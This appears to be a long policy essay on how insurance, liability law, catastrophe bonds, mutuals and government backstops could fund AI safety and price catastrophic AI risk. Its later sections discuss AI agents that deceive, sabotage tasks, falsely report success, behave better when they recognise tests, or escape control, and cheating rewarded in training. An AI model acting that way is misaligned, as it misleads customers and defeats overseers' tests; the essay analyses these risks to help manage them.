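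The nearest thing to insurer-funded research on shared AI risk is a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the study's warning that AI losses can spread together even among clients with different providers. That warning is useful to the whole market, and it gives reason to doubt that a backup model from another developer will contain a failure. Zurich did not wait for its competitors to share the cost. A study of this kind is presumably much cheaper than a laboratory, and an insurer can use it immediately to decide how many similar clients to accept.

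## Proposals to insure catastrophes caused by AI

Insurers could probably pay for many of the shared failures that Zurich studied. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, such as a failure on the scale of the CrowdStrike computer outage of 2024, but almost none for costlier ones. They consider AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control uninsurable, and compare them to the 9/11 attacks, which cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost it about $20 trillion.

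Even $50 billion of coverage is well beyond what any company can buy today. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and that no company has more than about $20 billion in total coverage. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, and a second pandemic would cost 18 times that amount.

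### What model developers can buy

In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, or 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion ceiling (Insurance Journal 2025, citing the Financial Times). One source put the figure much lower, and all the sources thought the cover fell far short of the potential losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

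When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely. Insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. This is better evidence of how limited the cover is, because a catastrophe would cost far more.

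Developers' ordinary insurance policies would be of little help in a catastrophe. Brokers told Trout that these policies would probably pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those caused by invented facts. But nearly all the policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a model brought down a power grid, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the policy didn't mention AI.

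### Losses larger than the company

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes is **judgment-proof**. If a disaster has a yearly probability p and would cause harm H, and the company owns assets A, the company can expect to pay

p × min(H, A)

each year, while society expects to lose p × H. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Suppose a developer with that much money runs a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster (the probability and the harm are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay at most $131 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only 13% of what preventing the disaster is worth.

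Limited assets also affect which safety measures are worth buying. Halving the probability of the disaster would save the developer $65.5 million a year, but halving the harm, to $500 billion, would save it nothing, because the smaller disaster would still take everything it owns. The developer therefore has no financial reason to pay for research on containing a disaster already under way, unless containment could bring the harm below $131 billion.

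The worst outcomes might leave no courts and nobody to sue, so liability wouldn't make anyone pay for them. Victims may also be unable to prove who is responsible, for example if thousands of agents built on several developers' models together crashed a market.

More insurance money would do little to change this. A $20 billion policy would raise the sum available to victims in the example from $131 billion to $151 billion. Trout accepts that insurers can do little about the limited assets of the biggest developers, and bases the case for insurance on other problems. Developers are racing for market share, competitors benefit from each other's safety research without paying for it, and one company's accident would damage the reputation of them all. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the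 danger. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster might take the risk more seriously. If that is right, the inspections and research an insurer demands matter more than the money it provides.

### Damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused a smaller accident that could have been a disaster, a court could make the developer pay **punitive damages** on top of compensating the victim. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, names two obstacles in American law: victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. By February 2026, Weil had added compulsory insurance requirements that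 increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk on the plan.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which makes the expected harm $100 million. The same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident first (again, the figures are invented). To make the developer face the full $100 million in advance, the damages after the small accident would have to be

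$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

A rich developer could pay $10 billion, though it could never pay $1 trillion.

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents that warn of a larger danger while leaving that danger in place. Suppose a filter stops 10% of the small accidents but cuts the risk of disaster by only 2%. The developer would be rewarded too much for the filter, because it would save 10% of its expected damages, or $10 million, while reducing the expected harm from a disaster by only $2 million.

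Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to a critic and wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. In the example, a 10% cut in accidents brings a 2% cut in the risk of disaster, a ratio of 0.2. Multiplying the damages by 0.2 reduces them to $2 billion, and the filter then saves the developer exactly the $2 million it is worth. If the most cost-effective remedy were research on hidden aims, and it reduced both risks by the same percentage, the ratio would be 1 and the damages would return to $10 billion.

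This is the most precise proposal so far to make developers pay for the risk of severe failures before they happen, and it would reward research that reduces that risk. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster. If one expert witness put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the proper damages would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Few judges would be comfortable choosing between those figures, and a developer would find it hard to plan a research budget around them.

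The plan also depends on a victim claiming damages. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face has not publicly claimed damages, so there is no award for a court to add to.

Compulsory insurance could influence developers before any accident happened. A developer that wanted to release a more dangerous model would first need to persuade an insurer to issue a larger policy, and might have to fund new safety tests to do so. But no insurer can offer a policy big enough to cover the worst outcomes, so Weil keeps punitive damages for the uninsurable risk.

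### A mutual on the nuclear model

Trout prefers to copy the nuclear industry's liability rules. For a narrow class of catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, victims would not need to prove carelessness (strict liability) and could sue only the developer, not the deployers or suppliers (exclusive liability). The developer's liability would also be limited, which makes it easier to insure.

Exclusive liability would put pressure on the companies that train the models, whereas most of today's AI insurance puts it on deployers. Strict liability would make it pointless to hide evidence of negligence, as some cyber insurers have helped clients do, because liability wouldn't depend on negligence.

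Strict liability also makes businesses insure injuries that many victims' health or other insurance already covers, and customers eventually pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that this extra cost could exceed the safety benefit. That is a good reason not to impose strict liability for minor errors such as a wrong refund, but a weaker reason to reject Trout's version, which covers only catastrophes.

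The limit on liability is harder to defend. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million, the nuclear companies collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. In a $100 billion accident, the government's share would be about $86.5 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the actual harm.

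For AI, a liability cap could weaken existing incentives. In 2025, Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, so a $20 billion cap would have made little difference to it then. A company with $131 billion could lose all of that without a cap, but only $20 billion with one. The cap would be worthwhile only if the insurer's supervision made up for the weaker incentive.

Weil and Trout also pull in opposite directions here. Punitive damages of uncertain size would make developers harder to insure, and limiting or barring them, which Trout and colleagues mention as an option, would remove the main part of Weil's plan. (Weil is one of the paper's authors, and it records the disagreement without settling it.)

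The insurer in Trout's plan would ideally be a mutual owned by the developers, modeled on the nuclear operators' NEIL. Members would pay premiums based on how risky they were and how much they used or sold their models, and would share the cost of safety research.

Suppose five developers form a mutual that would pay $20 billion after a disaster, and a research programme costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that disaster from 2% to 1% (all invented). The research saves the mutual

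1% × $20 billion = $200 million a year

so it is worth funding. A single member's share of the saving is only $40 million, so none would pay for the programme alone. But if the disaster would really cost $1 trillion, the research is worth $10 billion a year to society, and the mutual's own finances would justify spending no more than 2% of that. A mutual solves the free-rider problem among developers without making them bear the harm to everyone else.

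Developers probably won't create a mutual on their own. Trout expects them to insure themselves through **captives**, subsidiaries that insure their own parent companies, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A captive cannot act as an independent check on its owner and has no reason to fund research that helps the owner's rivals. Trout therefore proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual. If that failed, governments would require developers to insure against catastrophes and bar them from using captives to do so. The state could then make insurers offer the cover through a joint company. Trout wants the requirement limited to catastrophes because developers already lose customers over routine failures.

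Under a related idea, if a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, the other developers would have to pay what it still owed. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors' safety, and a careful developer would have a reason to share its safety research with a careless one. The careful developer could fairly object that it had no power to stop the other's project. A mutual insurer with the right to inspect its members would partly address that objection.

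### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers lack. An investor who buys a **catastrophe bond** puts money into a trust and earns a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster occurs, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investor gets the money back.

The interest rate could reward safety. Suppose two developers each arrange a $500 million bond, and investors want 6% a year from one and 10% from the other, which they consider more dangerous. The second developer would pay an extra $20 million a year, and could save that much by convincing investors that it was as safe as the first. Some proponents hope that these rates would combine what many investors know about AI risk.

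Investors in catastrophe bonds would know far less about a model than its developer does. They would need audits and tests before they could set a sensible price, so a bond market would depend on safety assessment more than replace it. The bonds are also expensive, because the full sum has to sit in a trust from the start, and they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. The contract would also have to define the disaster. Investors can agree on the strength of a hurricane, but a developer and its bondholders could argue for years about whether a model had escaped control.

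### A government backstop

After the 9/11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped or sharply restricted terrorism coverage. Lenders often required this coverage, so major construction projects and commercial flights came to a halt. Insurers returned to the market after the US government created a backstop, a promise to share the largest losses. Trout and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. They think a disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars over five years, but they offer no detailed model of this.

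A backstop would compensate victims and keep businesses running, but whether it made AI safer would depend on who paid for it. Consider again the developer with $131 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Halving that chance is worth $65.5 million a year to the developer. If the government took over all liability above $20 billion for nothing, halving the chance would save the developer and its insurer only

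0.05% × $20 billion = $10 million

and the incentive would shrink by 85%. The terrorism programme has this weakness. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

If the government charged for the backstop according to risk, a fair premium for its $980 billion share of the disaster would be $980 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $490 million a year in premiums, much more than it would save with no backstop. Trout proposes something like this for disasters that private insurers cannot cover, and suggests spending the premiums on safety and on managing disruption from AI. No other proposal links insurance to research funding as directly. Five developers paying $980 million each would provide $4.9 billion a year.

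This would be more a tax on risk than insurance. Trout acknowledges this for disasters that could end humanity, since nobody would be left to compensate. It would also require an official estimate of the risk. If the government put the chance of disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the premium would fall to $98 million, so developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for the lower figure. Classified government tests of models' weapons and hacking abilities might help with the estimate, and Trout and colleagues suggest sharing summary scores with insurers.

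Governments rescue important industries and help disaster victims whether or not they have promised to, so developers already have a free, unwritten backstop. Putting it in law would at least let the government demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. This is a good reply to the usual objection that a backstop encourages recklessness, but it only supports a backstop that charges developers for their risk.

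### Judging deception without claims

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could make good use of any of this. They accept that insurers may handle some AI risks well, such as crashes involving driverless cars, which are visible and frequent enough to count. But they expect AI-assisted attacks and other catastrophes to be too rare to model, with no agreement about which safeguards work. Insurers would also lack the experts to examine complex systems, and clients would press them to keep inspections light. They argue that greater liability would then lead insurers to limit their clients' legal exposure, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards, without reducing the danger.

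Trout replies that every new risk starts without claims data, and that AI is in one way easier to study than nuclear power because testers can cheaply attack a live model but not a reactor. Insurers also estimated the risk of nuclear accidents well with very little data.

Some of the objections apply less to a mutual. It could hire specialists, and its members could not leave for a laxer insurer, at least if the law required membership. It could also see its members' confidential records and collect every developer's near misses, such as the more than 80 that OpenAI reported to California, long before anyone filed a claim.

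If a member loses control of agents 80 times in a year, and the mutual would pay $20 billion if one of those incidents became a catastrophe, the mutual still could not price the member's coverage without knowing the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Nobody knows that chance.

| Assumed chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|
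| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.08% | about $16 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 8% | about $1.6 billion |

Both assumptions are defensible, but they lead to premiums that differ by a factor of 100. A mutual would have a strong reason to fund research that narrowed this range, for example on whether agents that escape a test could survive outside it. Even without knowing the true risk, the mutual could charge less to members with fewer near misses. But that would tempt members to record fewer of them, so the mutual would have to inspect members' logs itself.

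Deception is the hardest case for insurers. Trout says that AI insurers will face fewer adversaries than cyber insurers do, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". That exception covers some of the failures a catastrophe insurer would most need to detect. Unlike a reactor, a model might behave better when it is being inspected, and the British institute's replays did not rule this out for newer Claude models. A mutual could compare how models act in tests and in ordinary use. It could also require members to test new methods for detecting hidden aims on models deliberately trained to have them. If those methods failed, the mutual would know that its prices were unreliable but still wouldn't have better ones.

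A mutual could probably judge a developer's conduct long before it could judge the model. It could check whether staff stop a test after a serious alarm, limit what an untested model can access, and investigate near misses properly. These checks don't require knowing the model's goals, and they would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026.

There are so few leading developers that a mutual might have only four or five members, and each might go easy on the others in the hope of receiving the same treatment. Trout argues that a mutual is independent because no single member controls its board, but that may not prevent such leniency. A few independent directors and outside reinsurers with money at stake would make leniency less likely. Trout also notes that antitrust law would bar the mutual from arbitrarily excluding a developer, so it would need clear safety grounds to refuse a dangerous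 one.

### What legislatures have adopted

California requires large AI companies to report the risks they pose, but not to insure against them. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also makes these companies report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers. The law would fine a company at most $1 million, even if an incident killed more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes.

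Schwarcz and Wolff welcome mandatory disclosure because the reports could supply the kind of data that insurers never collected on cyberattacks. Trout also supports it, but as a first step towards insurance. A future mutual insurer could use the same reports.

The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective AI products, but it doesn't require them to insure against catastrophes.

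No legislature appears to have created a developers' mutual, a backstop for AI disasters or punitive damages for near misses. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues still described mutuals, catastrophe bonds, new liability rules and backstops as ideas to explore further. Developers could start a mutual without a new law, but none has announced one.

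## Which failures attract money and which do not

No developers' mutual or government backstop is in place, so any money for AI safety has to reach researchers through lawsuits, ordinary insurance policies or certificates. The table traces nine kinds of failure through these channels. A dash means that no clear public example has been found, though private ones may exist.

| Failure | Sued over | Covered | Tested for a certificate | Priced | Research funded by insurers or certifiers |
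|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | Suits against Air Canada, Google and OpenAI | Yes | Quarterly | By aiSure | Perhaps, through aiSure's lower premiums |
| Data leak | Mostly breaches without AI | Yes | Yes | By analogy with ordinary breaches | – |
| Unsafe tool call | – | Yes | Quarterly | In an experiment | – |
| Prompt injection | – | By Cowbell | Quarterly | Discounts proposed | – |
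| False reports of success | – | Possibly, as inaccurate output | Not by name | The log-based score misses many | – |
| Deception or sabotage | States' suits against OpenAI | Unclear | Not by name | – | – |
| Multi-agent failure | – | Unclear | Tests proposed | – | Zurich's study of shared losses |
| Catastrophic misuse | – | Very little | Developer's own results | – | – |
| Loss of control | California's suit against OpenAI | Small losses, by Cowbell | – | – | – |

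State attorneys general have sued OpenAI over agents that deceive people and attack outside systems, but no insurer is known to adjust a developer's premium based on a model's tendency to do either.

The failures in the upper rows are easier to insure partly because insurers can base prices on past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that a data breach or bad financial advice creates much the same legal exposure whether it comes from an agent or an employee. A deceptive agent is probably most like a dishonest employee, whom companies can also insure against. But a company's employees seldom all become dishonest at once, while an update can change every copy of an agent on the same day.

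Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse, partly because insurance can encourage crime. Some scholars find, for example, that ransomware became more profitable once victims were insured against it.

False reports of success fall between routine and severe failures because they happen often and cost customers money, but are also a form of deception. An agent that reports a refund it never issued gives an insurer an ordinary commercial reason to care about honesty.

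### A policy with a $50 million limit

Suppose an AI vendor has an insurance policy that pays up to $50 million for any one loss, with no deductible (the figures are invented). Its agents' routine failures cost $4 million a year, which the insurer covers in full. The vendor also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $20 billion.

Halving the routine failures saves the insurer

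50% × $4 million = $2 million a year

Halving the chance of the disaster saves society

0.05% × $20 billion = $10 million a year

but saves the insurer only

0.05% × $50 million = $25,000 a year

Reducing the risk of disaster is worth five times as much to society as reducing routine failures, but only one-eightieth as much to the insurer, or nothing if the policy excludes the disaster. A research programme that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk of disaster would be an excellent bargain for the public, but an insurer that paid for it would lose $975,000 a year.

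The vendor's own assets close little of the gap. If they total $200 million, halving the risk is worth at most another $100,000 a year to the vendor.

If the limit were raised to $4 billion, the insurer would gain as much from halving the risk of disaster as from halving routine failures. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions for a single company is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. But several insurers normally split cover of that size, in an arrangement called a tower. If 20 insurers each took $200 million, halving the risk of disaster would save each of them only $100,000 a year, and they would face the problem of getting rivals to share the cost of research.

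The insurer's stake also depends on what counts as one loss. Suppose a bad dataset leads an agent to make a mistake that costs each of 1,000 customers $20,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each loss. The insurer pays $10 million if the mistakes are separate losses, but $5 million if they are a single loss. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and they suggest that AI policies should specify what links related errors. An insurer that treats widespread errors as one loss limits what it pays, but it has less reason to stop an error from spreading.

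### Capital and customers' fears

These sums leave out the capital that an insurer has to hold in case claims are much higher than it expects. The premium formula in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* includes a charge for this, based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the vendor's routine losses are a steady $4 million a year, the possible disaster adds

(0.1% ÷ 5%) × $50 million = $1 million

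to that average. Halving the chance of disaster removes $500,000 of it. With the charge set at 30% of the average, as in the paper's database example, and the formula's 5% addition to expected claims, the vendor's premium falls by

0.3 × $500,000 + 1.05 × $25,000 ≈ $176,000

That is seven times the insurer's saving on claims, but less than 2% of the benefit to society. Raising the charge to 100%, the level at which most of the paper's simulated portfolios covered their costs, would bring the saving to about $526,000.

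Capital matters more when one cause can affect many policyholders. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Suppose an insurer covers 100 vendors that all use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that costs each vendor $50 million. The insurer must hold $5 billion to cover that defect. If capital costs 8% a year, holding that much costs $400 million a year, compared with expected claims of $50 million. A circuit breaker that halved the number of vendors affected would save the insurer $25 million a year in expected claims and $200 million in capital costs.

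An insurer in that position would have a strong reason to pay for research on containing shared failures. However, it could free the same capital by excluding those failures from coverage instead. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently manage these risks with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions. Capital rules might also leave out the $20 billion disaster in the first example, because a 1-in-1,000 event at a single client falls outside a 1-in-200 test.

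Customers' fears could also draw money towards preventing rare disasters. If the vendor loses one $2 million contract because a customer worries about a rogue agent, that loss is 80 times what the insurer would save on claims by halving the risk. Customers do act on their worries about AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted to deliberately slowing AI adoption because of possible errors and malfunctions.

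Most of the AI risks that worry executives seem to be routine failures. Insurance Business' *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage* reports on a Munich Re survey in which 63% of executives wanted insurance against AI risks. Their biggest concerns were data privacy (52%), inaccurate outputs (42%), cyberattacks (42%) and a shortage of skills (36%). Cyberattacks can be catastrophic, but the other concerns closely match what insurers already cover and certifiers already test.

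A frightened customer also pays for reassurance, which may not require research. A bank that asked about sabotage might accept a certificate whose requirements don't include testing for it, unless someone on its staff read them closely.

### How much money there is

Premiums for AI cover are probably still small. Insurers mostly don't report them separately, and Trout and colleagues want regulators to require it, as American regulators did for cyber insurance. The best-known forecast, from Deloitte in 2024, is that global premiums will grow by 80% a year to about $4.8 billion in 2032, according to National Mortgage News' *Deloitte: AI insurance expected to reach $4.8 billion by 2032*. Working backwards at that rate gives a figure for 2026 of

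$4.8 billion ÷ 1.8^6 ≈ $141 million

This amount is only what the forecast implies, and part of it would be for AI systems that are not agents. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects cyber premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, more than a hundred times as much. The AI market could grow faster than the forecast if losses mount. Deloitte's *Risk insurance for AI* notes that cyber premiums rose substantially after attacks in the United States doubled between 2016 and 2019.

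A single policy costs from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, for coverage limits between $2 million and $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

Existing insurance discounts give a rough upper limit on what discounts for AI agents could fund. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. A vendor with a $300,000 premium could save $75,000 with a 25% discount, which might pay for an audit but not for a research team. If every buyer in a $141 million market received that discount, the savings would total about $35 million a year. OpenAI would spend that much in 70 days at the reported cost of reviewing its agents' attacks. Vendors would also spend most of the savings on the filters, logs and tests they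 needed to qualify for the discount.

Insurers can also spend on prevention directly, and Trout and colleagues argue that this pays. Between 2018 and 2024, the quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums did far better than the market average, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened during the ransomware surge. They credit careful selection of clients and help with security, but any ranking of insurers by their results will show a gap between the top and the bottom, even if luck explains much of it. They also cite a stronger example, a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%, though companies that buy insurance may simply be more careful than companies that don't.

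Spending on audits and red teaming is harder to add up. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in Britain alone, though few if any have accreditation from the national body. If 500 vendors each spent $100,000 a year on audits and quarterly tests, the total would be $50 million, more than the discounts above. Certification may therefore become the larger source of money. Most of it would pay for repeating known tests, although testing firms might invest some of their profits in better ones.

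Insurers and certifiers have mainly published research about insurance. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen studied how losses spread between clients, the Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters about possible claims, and AIUC led work on a blueprint for the market. These studies could help insurers avoid bad risks and set better prices, but none was designed to make a model less deceptive. Trout and colleagues credit the work on alignment and dangerous capabilities to model developers, academic laboratories, government institutes, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

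Multi-agent failure is the most likely exception. About 50 people may study it full time. If each costs $300,000 a year, the whole field costs $15 million a year. 1% of the implied $141 million in premiums would pay for nearly five more researchers, increasing the field by almost a tenth. Insurers also have an interest in the results, because a failure that spreads between agents could produce claims from hundreds of their clients at once.

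### The model developer's missing bill

Trout and colleagues defend excluding failures of the underlying model by arguing that no single deployer can control them. Charging a travel company for a defect in somebody else's model wouldn't fix the defect, but it might persuade the company to choose a different model.

Suppose $1.5 million of the vendor's $4 million in routine losses comes from the model, and the insurer excludes that portion. If the developer halves these failures, the vendor saves $750,000 a year and the insurer saves nothing. The developer's legal costs hardly change either, because its contract limits what the vendor can recover from it. AIUC-1 doesn't require the developer to reduce these failures, because it has no controls for companies that supply models.

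The developer can still gain through sales. The vendor would pay up to $750,000 a year more for the better model, and thousands of vendors might do the same. This gives the developer an incentive to reduce invented facts and failed tasks, even without an insurer. The incentive works badly for severe failures. A vendor can compare how often two models invent refund policies, but it has no such record of which one is more likely to cause a disaster.

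The exclusion is also hard to enforce. To find out whether the model caused a loss, a claims adjuster might have to run the same prompts on the model without the vendor's software around it. The adjuster would then check the data the vendor used for further training, the documents the agent retrieved and the instructions it received. Trout and colleagues admit few claims will be large enough to justify this. Insurers may therefore pay for many small model failures that their policies exclude, while contesting the large ones.

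If so, insurers would have a reason to ask which model each client uses and to charge more for models with a worse record. They could also publish losses by model, as the Highway Loss Data Institute does for cars. Customers who paid higher premiums because of a developer's model would soon complain to the developer. But Trout and colleagues also want insurers to get data on clients' use of AI from the developers, and an insurer that depended on a developer for data might hesitate to publish a poor rating of that developer's model.

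CSIS says the insurance industry is regulating AI "by withdrawal" instead of setting standards. Even this withdrawal has a weak effect on model developers, because it affects them only if deployers slow down or switch to another developer.

### Does work on routine failures help with severe ones?

Trout and colleagues call insurance for ordinary uses of agents the "proving ground" for insuring developers against rare disasters. Both kinds of insurance need incident data, standards, audits, technical tests and monitoring. An insurer that has spent years investigating databases deleted by agents will have staff who can read an agent's logs, contracts that require those logs, and some idea of which tests predict real losses. Assembling all of this after a catastrophe would be much harder.

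Logs are probably the best example. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li says agents are hard to price because their audit trails are thin and their behaviour can vary between runs. Li is an actuarial consultant at the insurer Amerisure and wants to price ordinary losses, but a researcher looking for sabotage needs the same records. If an agent sabotages one task in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 logs will probably contain no examples, while ten million logs should contain about 100. Insurers could make complete logs a condition of cover, but researchers would benefit only if they could see them, and customers may not want to share records of their business.

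Large claims might also create demand for research into how models work internally. If a $50 million payment depended on whether the model or the vendor's software had caused a loss, both sides would have good reason to pay for a reliable answer. Trout and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal activity after an incident, though they doubt this will be practical soon. Researchers disagree about how much to trust these methods, and developers would have to give investigators extensive access to their models.

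Another of their suggestions comes closer to the severe failures. Once the science is good enough, they would like insurers to track agents' tendencies to flatter, cooperate or betray, because these could predict how large groups of agents will behave. They call the study of these tendencies an open research question worth funding. An insurer that based its prices on them would have a direct interest in how models tend to behave.

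The argument against relying on spillover is that an insurer can get most of what it wants without changing the model. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several leading models of similar ability and age, the results varied widely. Trout and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to safeguards, so an insurer that rewarded the better results would mainly be rewarding filters. Similarly, the safeguards around ChatGPT greatly reduced attacks in OpenAI's evaluation but left the underlying model unchanged.

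Narrow permissions have similar strengths and limits. Under the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues mention as a good practice, an agent may do at most two of the following: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. This can stop an attacker from using a web page to steal a company's files. It also limits what a deceptive agent can do. But the rule still allows an agent to see private data and change internal files, so the agent could sabotage those files. Customers will also want to loosen permissions as agents become more capable, since much of an agent's value comes from what it can do unsupervised.

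The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether reliability work reduces deception or sabotage is mostly indirect. Trout and colleagues report that measures of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have improved over successive models, while reliability has lagged behind capability. Honesty and reliability therefore seem to be separate qualities, though better training could still improve both.

OpenAI's account of how its training rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face attack offers more support for spillover. A failure that looks like poor work on a coding task may contribute to a much more serious one. If so, a customer who pays for a coding agent that doesn't cheat is also unknowingly paying for some protection against attacks. But this is one company's explanation after the event, and there was no comparison model trained to cheat less. The newer Claude models behaved better in the British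 institute's replays, but that result is harder to interpret because they may have recognised the tests.

In a direct experiment, researchers would take two copies of the same model, train one to stop falsely reporting success on customer-service and coding tasks, and then give both chances to sabotage unrelated work, including some that the models were unlikely to recognise as tests. If the trained copy sabotaged less, insurers could support research on deception simply by charging less for agents that report their failures honestly. If it sabotaged just as often, or only hid the sabotage better, vendors could earn the same discount by making a dangerous model look safe.
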